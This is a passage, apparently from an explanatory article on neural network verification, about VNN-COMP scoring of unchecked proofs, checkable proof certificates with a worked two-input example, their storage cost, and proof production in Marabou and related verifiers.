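VNN-COMP doesn't separate tighter bounds from wrong ones. The developers of the verifier NNV say that one of its modes gives only probabilistic guarantees, but any proof NNV reports earns the usual 10 points. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported 190 proofs in 2025 and 93 in 2026, and none of the 93 were counted as incorrect. The competition reports don't specify which mode produced the 2025 results.

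### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone can run the network on it. For a claimed proof, however, the verifier usually outputs only "holds", which gives the user nothing to check. With proof production, the verifier also outputs a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

For "y is below 2.5" in the two-input network, the certificate could list the four combinations of signs and a sum of inequalities for each:

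| Positive ReLU inputs | Output | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 and z2 | 2x1 | x1 ≤ 1, twice | y ≤ 2 |
| Only z1 | x1 + x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Only z2 | x1 − x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 1 | y ≤ 2 |
| Neither | 0 | none | y = 0 |

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that each sum is correct. It can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the cases or the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints in a case contradict each other.

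Linear bound propagation allows an even shorter certificate. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can supply the slopes it found and the checker can repeat the calculation once with exact arithmetic. A bug in the search for slopes could then make the bound loose but not false. The checker must also verify the intermediate bounds, since the lines depend on them.

The main drawback is the amount of data to store. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments, branch and bound with Big-M used about 68,600 pieces per property on average on the Base network. About half of these would be final pieces, each of which needs its own multipliers. Storing just one number for each of the network's 3,172 ReLUs on every final piece would take about 109 million numbers, or almost a gigabyte. The verifier also has to record this data as it runs, and the checker needs time to read it.

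Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates of this kind to the verifier Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases on the ACAS Xu networks with little extra running time, but those networks have only 300 hidden neurons each. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) extended proof production to verifiers that first replace the network with a smaller abstraction. NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and checking proofs.

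A checked certificate shows that the bound is valid for the mathematical network that the checker reads. It doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network, which Szász and colleagues exploited, or detect a property that fails to express what the user meant. It also doesn't show how close the bound is to the exact value. But if two verifiers both produce valid certificates for the same instance, the higher bound on the margin is the tighter one.

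VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates, which the organisers of the 2025 and 2026 editions describe as a longer-term goal. They also plan to explore scoring tools against the known answers on benchmarks such as SAT ReLU.
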